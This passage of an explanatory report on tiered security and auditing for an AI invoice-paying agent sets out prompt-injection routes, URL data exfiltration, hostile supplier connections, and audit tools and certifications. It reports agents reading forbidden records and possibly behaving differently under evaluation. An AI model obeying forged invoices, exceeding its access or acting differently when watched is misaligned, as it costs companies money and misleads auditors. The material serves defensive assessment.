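| Logging | The log shows what each approver saw and how long each took | Testers add false proposals to the queue, and the tier fails if both people approve one |
| Stopping and recovery | Removing an account cancels all payments waiting for it | A timed drill |

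A change to an existing supplier's bank details counts as a new payee.

This baseline relies on two people. The May guidance suggests agreement among several agents plus one person, but agents that run on the same model may all accept the same forgery. Two people can also make the same mistake, especially if each assumes the other has phoned the supplier, so the log should record who made the call.

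Tier 3 makes the two approvers trusted components. If both approve a thief's account, the payment service will accept it, and reconciliation may find nothing wrong because the payments match real orders and go to an account on the list. Without the €500 limit on new accounts, the thief could receive up to €5,000 a day until the real supplier complained. The company should run the tier 2 tests with proposals switched off, so that careful approvers don't hide a weakness in the checker.

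### The greatest loss at tier 2

Suppose an attacker takes complete control of the agent just after a reconciliation, and staff discover it at the next one, two days later. Then

greatest loss = €5,000 a day × 2 days = €10,000

The €500 limit doesn't lower this figure, because the attacker could make ten payments a day instead of one. The limit is there for single mistakes, such as a misread amount.

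The actual loss would probably be much smaller. The agent can pay only approved accounts, so most of the €10,000 would go to real suppliers, who could return it or count it toward later invoices. The order check would also block many of the payments, but the calculation leaves this check out, so the figure still holds if the order records are wrong.

The figure does rest on other assumptions, and some are easy to get wrong.

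| Assumption | Greatest loss if it is false |
|---|---|
| All copies of the agent share one limit | €30,000 with three copies that each have their own |
| The limit covers any 24 hours, not a calendar day | €15,000, because the two days from noon on Monday touch three dates |
| Staff reconcile on time, or payments stop | €15,000 if a Friday reconciliation is followed by one on Monday |
| Staff recognize the wrong payments and stop the agent | €150,000 after 30 days |
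| Nothing the agent holds can move money past the checker | The whole balance of the account |

Agents that share a limit can exceed it when they request payments at the same time. Suppose they have spent €4,600 in the past 24 hours and two copies each request a €400 payment. If the checker looks up the total for both requests before it records either payment, it allows both, and the total reaches €5,400. To prevent this, the checker has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Wei and Xiong prove that such reservations keep spending within a shared limit when many agents act at once. If the bank doesn't confirm a payment, the reservation should stay in place until someone finds out what happened.

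The €10,000 limit also applies per incident, not per year. A company that finds the fraud and restarts the agent without fixing the weakness could lose another €10,000 over the next two days, so it should keep the agent at tier 1 until it knows the cause.

The figure excludes payments that a clerk releases. A hijacked agent could draft a €40,000 payment to an approved supplier, for example, and a clerk might release it. The figure also excludes other losses, such as leaked prices and the cost of the investigation.

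### Why a clean attack test gives no such limit

Suppose the agent had no spending limits, the account held €400,000, and testers sent 10,000 forged invoices without causing a single wrong payment. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would probably be below 0.03%. At that rate, the average loss per forged invoice would be at most

0.03% × €400,000 = €120

But €120 is an average. The maximum loss is still €400,000, because one successful attack could empty the account. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the average to €12 but would not change the maximum. To limit the maximum loss by testing alone, the company would have to show that the success rate is exactly zero, which no number of failed attacks can do.

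The average isn't reliable either, since it holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. They think the resulting gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

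The spending limit needs testing too, because a bug in the checker could break it. But the checker is a short program that testers can read, and they can try amounts just above and below €5,000 and send many requests at once without having to guess what a fraudster will write. Attack tests are still useful for estimating how often the company might lose up to €10,000, which testers can't work out from the limit.

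### The agent gains web browsing

Some suppliers send a link instead of an attachment, so suppose the company lets the agent open web pages. Everything else, including the payment limits, stays the same.

The deployment now fails the tier 1 isolation requirement, because a forged invoice can make the agent leak other suppliers' prices by putting them in a web address. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it, so the deployment loses all three tiers. A buyer who checked only the payment limits would miss this, because the agent still can't pay an unapproved account and the most money it can lose is still €10,000.

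The company can regain the tiers and keep using the links. A separate program with no language model could copy each address from the email exactly as written, refuse addresses inside the company's network, download the file and pass it to the agent like an attachment. The agent then could not add data to the address. The company would need to repeat the isolation tests before restoring the tiers.

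A change like this is easy to miss. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a machine-readable record of what an agent may do, with fields for its tools, network access, credentials, approval steps, emergency stop and logs. They wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Software that compared the old and new records identified the type of change every time.

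That is a good result, but it covers only changes that somebody records. If a developer switches on browsing without updating the record, the two versions will still match. So the company should generate the record from the live settings and compare it with the approved one before each release.

### An attacker controls a supplier's connection

Now suppose browsing is off again, and the company has connected the agent to one large supplier's software. The connection reports deliveries so the warehouse doesn't have to type them in, and the company has accepted it as a fourth trusted component. Then an attacker, who could be an intruder or the supplier itself, gains control of the connection.

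The attacker can now report deliveries that never happened, so the deployment no longer meets the rule that an invoice must match a delivery record the attacker can't write to. It loses tier 2, and therefore tier 3. At tier 1 the agent only drafts payments, so the deployment keeps that tier as long as its requests to the supplier have a fixed form that can't carry other suppliers' data.

The €10,000 figure no longer holds either, even though the spending limit still works. Staff reconcile payments against the same delivery records, so the payments appear to match. A dishonest supplier with enough open orders could collect up to €5,000 a day until someone counted the stock.

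| Requirement | With web browsing | With a hostile supplier connection |
|---|---|---|
| No route for data to leave (tier 1) | Fails | Holds if requests have a fixed form |
| Bank accounts come only from the approved list (tier 1) | Holds | Holds |
| Delivery records are out of the attacker's reach (tier 2) | Holds | Fails |
| €5,000 in any 24 hours (tier 2) | Holds | Holds |
| Reconciliation finds wrong payments (tier 2) | Holds | Fails |
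| Highest tier left | None | Tier 1 |

Comparing records would not reveal this change, because nothing in the company's deployment is different. The company would learn of it only from the supplier or from missing goods. It can restore tier 2 by having warehouse staff record deliveries again.

Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over MCP, a widely used connection protocol. About 41% of them exposed tools without any authentication, so an attacker may not need to break in. Researchers also tested 119 servers that used the login standard OAuth, and each had at least one authentication flaw. A large supplier's servers may be better than servers in general, but a company shouldn't trust a connection only because it has a login.

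### A tier statement for the buyer

Dutta and Moharir suggest questions for a reviewer to ask about an agent, including what it can do without a human, what sensitive data it can see and whether anyone could reconstruct an incident. A buyer also needs to know which attackers the vendor considered and how much money is at stake. A statement for tier 2 might read:

> In this example, release 5.0 of the invoice agent is at tier 2. It pays invoices without asking anyone, up to €500 each and €5,000 in any 24 hours, and only to accounts on your approved list. Your staff release anything larger. The agent can read invoices and order records, but it can't change a supplier's bank account, open web pages or send email. These limits hold against anyone who can email your accounts mailbox, even if that person takes full control of the agent. The agent could then pay out at most €10,000 wrongly before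 you noticed, if you reconcile every two days, recognize wrong payments and stop the agent. That figure excludes payments your staff release and the cost of any investigation. The limits depend on your payment service, the policy checker and the log store, which records every request and which the agent can't alter. They don't cover a dishonest employee, whom your internal audit should catch, or a compromised bank, which your bank contract covers. In November 2026, outside testers who knew the design sent 10,000 forged invoices over 30 days, revising them after failures. None caused a payment outside the limits, but six caused the agent to pay a genuine invoice early. This statement lapses on June 1, 2027, or sooner if anyone changes the model, tools, settings or supplier connections, or if a connected supplier reports a break-in.

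## How a tier is audited

The tier statement for release 5.0 is an unverified vendor claim until an audit checks it against evidence. The auditor must repeat the vendor's tests, establish which deployment the claim covers, question the limits the vendor chose, and decide how long the result should remain valid.

### Fix the version and scope

The auditor first records the release, model version, instructions, tools, permissions, connections and settings under audit. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character, lets the company check later whether the audited version is still running. This is easy for the invoice agent, whose model runs on the company's own servers. A company that rents a model over the internet can't hash it and has to trust the provider to announce changes.

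The record must include the buyer's own settings, since someone there may have raised the €5,000 limit to €50,000.

Companies with many agents usually can't audit them all at once. According to Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor, they typically start with the agents that act most independently, read the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. That is sensible, but a high-risk agent may rely on the output of a low-risk one. If a separate agent decides which emails the audited agent treats as invoices, the auditor should either include that agent in the audit or assume that an attacker controls its output.

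### Challenge the threat model

Next, the auditor lists who can write to each source the agent reads and compares that list with the attackers in the vendor's statement. This has to come before the tests because the threat model determines which tests to run.

The auditor should also check each exclusion. The statement for release 5.0 excludes two threats, leaving a compromised bank to the bank contract and dishonest employees to internal audit. The auditor should read the contract and ask internal audit when it last examined the accounts team. If the contract doesn't cover payments submitted by the company's own software, nobody has accepted that risk, and the exclusion isn't justified.

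### Read the code, settings and logs

The auditor then checks whether the controls exist. For release 5.0, that means reading the code that compares each account with the approved list, looking up the limits in the live settings, and confirming who can write to the log store.

Software can do part of this reading. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that examines an agent's code and configuration without running them. It looks for exposed passwords, excessive permissions, and ways outside text could reach a dangerous operation such as a database command. The paper compares it with two general-purpose scanners on 22 samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities.

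| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 |

Bandit's figures add up to only 37, so its results aren't strictly comparable. Part of the gap comes from configuration files for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. These files contained ten of the 42 vulnerabilities, and Semgrep found none of the ten. Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so a company could run it on every release.

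Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark, so the scanner may do worse on unfamiliar code. It works mainly on Python and follows data only within a single function. If one function in the invoice agent reads a PDF and passes the text to another that runs a database command, the scanner could miss the connection.

It also hides findings that are probably false alarms, and an auditor shouldn't ignore those. A finding in a function that the model can call starts with a confidence of 0.90. If the code seems to check or clean the data first, the scanner multiplies that by 0.20:

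0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

The results omit anything that scores below 0.30. Checking a value's type is one of the steps that lower the score, but a malicious database command is text, so it would pass a check that the value is text.

Logs can show whether a control has worked in practice. Suppose the log holds 20,000 payments, and 20 of them went out without a matching delivery record. An auditor who reads 60 entries at random would probably miss the problem:

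chance of seeing at least one = 1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 6%

A query that compares all 20,000 entries with the delivery records would find all 20. The auditor should also compare the log with the bank's statement, because a payment that bypassed the policy checker may not be in the log.

### Try to trigger the weaknesses

A weakness in the code may be harmless if no attacker can reach it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, automate the step from suspicion to demonstration. Their tool works as follows:

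1. It maps the agent's components and how they call one another and exchange data.
2. It marks possible weaknesses on the map, using public vulnerability databases and a search of the code by an AI coding agent. It also marks the agent's defenses.
3. It looks for routes from places where outside input enters to operations that could do damage, and writes an attack for each route.
4. It hides the attack in a realistic task of several turns, runs the agent with its defenses on, and checks whether a violation occurs.

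AgentLens produced 70 routes across five popular open-source coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. Twelve of the vulnerabilities already have numbers in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The process took about 40 minutes per agent.

In a separate comparison on Langflow, software for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found three, and Agent Audit had no confirmed findings. The comparison covers only one program, and Agent Audit doesn't try to trigger vulnerabilities, so it is better as a quick first pass than as a competitor.

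If each confirmed vulnerability used one route, 26 routes produced no confirmed vulnerability. A defense may have blocked those attacks, or the attacks may have been poor. The auditor can't mark such a route as safe without finding out which.

Lv and colleagues also assume that the auditor is a trusted insider who can see the source code, prompts, permissions and defenses. An outside auditor needs the same access, which the vendor may be reluctant to give. Without it, the auditor can still send forged invoices, but a run of failed attacks would be weak evidence that the agent is secure.

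### Check how the agent reached its answer

An invoice agent might open payroll files it should not read, then pay the right supplier the right amount. A test that checked only the payment would count this as a success.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to check what agents do within a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and passes messages between agents. HarnessAudit logs every tool call, every file or record the agents open, and every message they exchange. It applies rules that the agents can't see and doesn't rely on their own reports. The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, and each task contains plausible files or records that the agents aren't supposed to touch. The users in these tasks are honest, so most violations happen without an attacker.

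The overall score is

score = B × (0.70 × T + 0.15 × V + 0.15 × S)

B measures how well the agents stay within their boundaries, T measures task completion, V measures the validity of their steps, and S measures stability under disturbances such as injected instructions, vague requests and tool errors. All four range from 0 to 1.

| Harness and model | Boundaries | Task completion | Overall score |
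|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

These are five of the ten combinations tested. Liu and colleagues give the best overall score as 0.32 in their text, but their own results show 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the formula agrees:

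0.77 × (0.70 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.42) ≈ 0.41

Combinations that completed more tasks tended to break more boundaries, and longer runs had more violations. Usually, the agent applied a reasonable tool to the wrong file or record. Finance and office tasks were especially prone to this because they need many records. An auditor of the invoice agent should therefore closely check which suppliers' records it opens for each invoice.

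Boundary scores depended on the harness as well as the model. Moving GPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to Codex lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.34, while moving Opus 4.6 to Claude Code raised its score from 0.34 to 0.43. A company that changes the software around the model after an audit can't assume that the result still holds.

The models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. GPT-5.4 also graded the parts that fixed rules couldn't, including in its own runs. Liu and colleagues call B a safety gate, but it only scales the result, so a run that respected half its boundaries would still get half its score. In a tier audit, one forbidden look at the payroll should fail the requirement.

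### Met, failed or not determined

The auditor should give each requirement one of three results. Suppose the audit of release 5.0 found the following:

| Requirement | What the auditor saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service fills in the bank account (tier 1) | The code does this, and no forged invoice changed an account | Met |
| The agent can't write to the log store (tier 1) | Every attempt failed | Met |
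| All copies share one €5,000 limit (tier 2) | Many copies asked at the same moment and spent €5,400 | Failed |
| Staff notice wrong payments within two days (tier 2) | The company postponed the drill | Not determined |

Two rules turn this list into a tier:

confirmed tier = highest tier at which every requirement, including those of lower tiers, is met

possible tier = highest tier at which no requirement, including those of lower tiers, has failed

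If the deployment meets all the other requirements, its confirmed and possible tiers are both 1. After the vendor fixes the limit and the auditor repeats that test, the possible tier rises to 2, but the confirmed tier stays at 1 until somebody runs the drill. The company should give the agent only the authority of the confirmed tier.

Auditors will feel the most pressure to change a result of "not determined", because the vendor can fairly say that nobody has found anything wrong. The report should state what was missing, such as a file or a drill, so the vendor can supply it. The judges in the AgentStripes trial differed mainly over which capabilities they could rate, and a list of what each auditor saw would settle many disputes of this kind.

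### When the result lapses

The audit report should name the changes that end the result. Most of them don't require a completely new audit.

| Event | What usually still counts | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tests of the payment service and policy checker, if their code is unchanged | Attack tests, and tests of the agent's judgment |
| New tool or connection | Tests of parts it can't reach | The threat model and the isolation tests |
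| Changed instructions | Limits that software enforces | Tests of how the agent behaves |
| Six months pass | Code inspection, if the hash still matches | Attack tests with current tools, staff drills and the checks on exclusions |
| Break-in or serious error | Results that didn't rely on the affected part | Everything that did |

The six-month figure is a judgment call. A company whose agent reads a public mailbox might prefer three months, since fraudsters' tools improve quickly.

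Software can enforce part of this by comparing the running version with the audited hashes and moving the agent to tier 1 if they differ. Agent Audit can flag MCP configurations that have drifted from an earlier baseline. Neither check can detect that the company has stopped phoning suppliers, so someone has to repeat the drills.

A rule that ends the tier after any change discourages the company from installing security fixes. The auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a list of small fixes that need only automated tests. Changes to the policy checker shouldn't be on that list, however small they look.

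### Who audits, and who pays

| Kind of audit | For the invoice agent | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The vendor checks its own product, or the company checks its own deployment | Whoever does the checking |
| Second-party | The buyer checks the vendor | The buyer |
| Third-party | An outside firm checks either of them and reports to others | Usually the organization under audit |

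First-party audits are the cheapest, and the auditors know the system best. But the auditors are also employees, and one who fails a release may have to explain the delay to the person who decides on their promotion. AgentLens assumes a first-party auditor.

A buyer who audits a vendor has good reason to look for faults, because the buyer's own money is at risk. But a vendor with 500 customers can't open its source code to 500 teams, and most customers don't have a team to send. The main argument for third-party audits is that one audit can serve all the customers.

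The vendor usually pays the outside auditor, and a vendor that can choose its auditor can pick one that asks fewer questions. This risk also affects SOC 2 reports, which assess how well service companies protect customers' data. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, oversees these reports. Its own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, acknowledges in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about their credibility.

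Buyers could share the cost of an audit, or a regulator or industry body could assign auditors and collect the fees. Either arrangement would give the auditor less reason to please the vendor, though buyers would first have to find one another. At a minimum, the audit report should state who paid and whether the vendor dismissed an earlier auditor.

### AIUC-1 in practice

The most developed certification for agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 covers prompt injection and unauthorized actions by agents.

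An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. After scoping, AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents, safeguards and test procedures with the standard, then helps the vendor close the gaps. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. AIUC repeats those tests every quarter between annual audits.

Schellman was the first accredited auditor. Sensiba, an accounting firm, has provisional accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, offers the certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

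Several certified products resemble the invoice agent. BlackLine says it has the first certified agent-based platform for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Fieldguide (2026) announced the same for agents that help accounting firms perform audits, so some auditors now use certified agents in their own work.

KPMG (2026) reports that its agent platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection. This total is hard to interpret without results for each category. If a quarter of 900 tests were independent injection attempts and all of them failed, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence.

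A quarterly retest is much better than an annual one, but it can't replace lapse conditions. If a vendor changes its model the day after a retest, customers could use the new version for three months before AIUC tests it. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask which edition of the standard applied, since AIUC revises it regularly.

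### One company in six roles

The main criticism of AIUC-1 is that AIUC does almost everything.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AIUC |
| Accredits the auditors | AIUC |
| Helps the vendor close gaps | AIUC |
| Runs the technical tests | AIUC |
| Collects evidence and writes the report | An auditor that the vendor chooses |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells insurance for certified agents | AIUC |

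Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it with credit ratings, which the rated company itself pays for, and which were often too generous before the crash of 2008, partly for that reason. AIUC also tests work it has helped to improve, and people tend to be slow to find fault with their own advice.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which didn't have to pay when a bond they had rated highly defaulted. How strong the incentive is depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears:

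expected profit = fees and premiums − chance of a claim × AIUC's share of the loss

Suppose a weak agent would bring AIUC $60,000 a year and has a 5% chance of causing a large claim. If AIUC's share of that claim were $1 million, certifying the agent would still earn it $10,000 on average. If its share were $5 million, it would lose $190,000 on average. These numbers are invented, so a buyer would need to ask how much cover certified vendors buy and how much of the risk AIUC passes on to other insurers. AIUC's financial incentive to reject weak agents also applies only to insured losses. A supplier's weeks-long wait for a misdirected payment may never cost AIUC anything.

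Another objection is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product counts as one and which tools, data and uses the audit includes. A vendor could certify an agent that drafts payments and sell one that sends them. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is listed only as "the agent", the audit probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

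Documents alone can also satisfy some requirements, especially in the safety and society domains, where the controls call for judgment. This is reasonable for some controls, such as an incident plan, where the plan itself is part of the best evidence. It is much less reasonable for claims about what the agent will do, and the buyer should ask for test results to support those. The problem is smaller for the invoice agent than for an agent that gives medical advice, because the most important claims about payments are easy to test.

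The AICPA's involvement may help answer the objection that the standard rests only on AIUC's own authority. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC jointly developed a certification that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

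The partnership gives AIUC-1 an established backer, but AIUC will still have a financial interest in the result. The SOC 2 half may also change soon, as comments on proposed criteria are due by January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

### Levels of assurance elsewhere

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI program grades companies by who checked their AI controls. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire about those controls. Level 2 adds outside certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. Zeltser points out that ISO 42001 covers the management system, not the behavior of an agent. A company could therefore reach Level 2 without anyone testing whether its invoice-processing agent accepts a forged invoice.

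The Cloud Security Alliance says companies in its STAR registry that also hold AIUC-1 certification can now display the AIUC-1 trustmark there. AIUC-1 involves quarterly attacks by testers. A buyer learns more from the two together than from either alone, because STAR examines the company and AIUC-1 examines the agent.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading AI developers, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. STAR for AI has no equivalent of that top level, since an auditor who relies on documents the company provides can't easily detect determined deception.

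That much assurance would be excessive for most invoice agents, but the idea behind the levels still applies, because every audit assumes some degree of honesty from the audited company. The easiest way for a vendor to cheat would be to supply a special copy for the test. The auditor of release 5.0 could therefore state whether the test copy came from the vendor or from the live system, and whether anyone confirmed that it matched the live version.

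Both schemes grade only the strength of the evidence, so neither can replace the tier statement.

### Outside auditors by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3. The deadline implements part of a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September.

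The commitment covers the six companies' internal controls, not tiers for individual deployments. If an auditor approves OpenAI's controls, that may be a reason to trust what OpenAI says about its models, but the approval won't show whether a company that builds an invoice agent on one of those models has set the right payment limit.

The minimum standards for those controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the audits must cover. The accord's value will depend largely on what those standards require.

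### Do certificates predict fewer incidents?

AIUC-1 is too new to show convincingly whether certification prevents incidents, but older schemes give some evidence. The UK government reports that organizations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security certification, make 92% fewer insurance claims. This is the most encouraging figure for any such scheme, but careful organizations may be both more likely to get certified and less likely to suffer an attack.

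That alone could produce a large gap. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and a certificate changes nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful, but only 20% of uncertified firms are, then

claims by certified firms = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

claims by uncertified firms = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

Certified firms would make 77% fewer claims, even though the certificate had not prevented any. A certificate that only identifies careful vendors is still useful to a buyer choosing between vendors, but it doesn't help a vendor that hopes the process will make its agent safer.

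A seal that is easy to get can also attract the sellers who most need to look honest. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Wetzels and colleagues similarly found trivial vulnerabilities in certified industrial products.

There doesn't seem to be good evidence either way for SOC 2. Many large customers demand a report from every supplier, so careful and careless companies both get one, and the report may not distinguish them well. The difference between the UK and TRUSTe results suggests that a certificate predicts more when it requires specific controls and careless firms can't easily obtain it.

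Finding out whether AIUC-1 works would take a large study. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year, compared with 2% of certified ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many agents in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

They would also have to compare agents with similar authority, since an agent that only reads mail can't send a wrong payment. AIUC is in a good position to start such a study because it holds both the certification results and the insurance claims. It could publish the number of claims per certified agent, including agents that narrowly passed, and let outsiders check the count.
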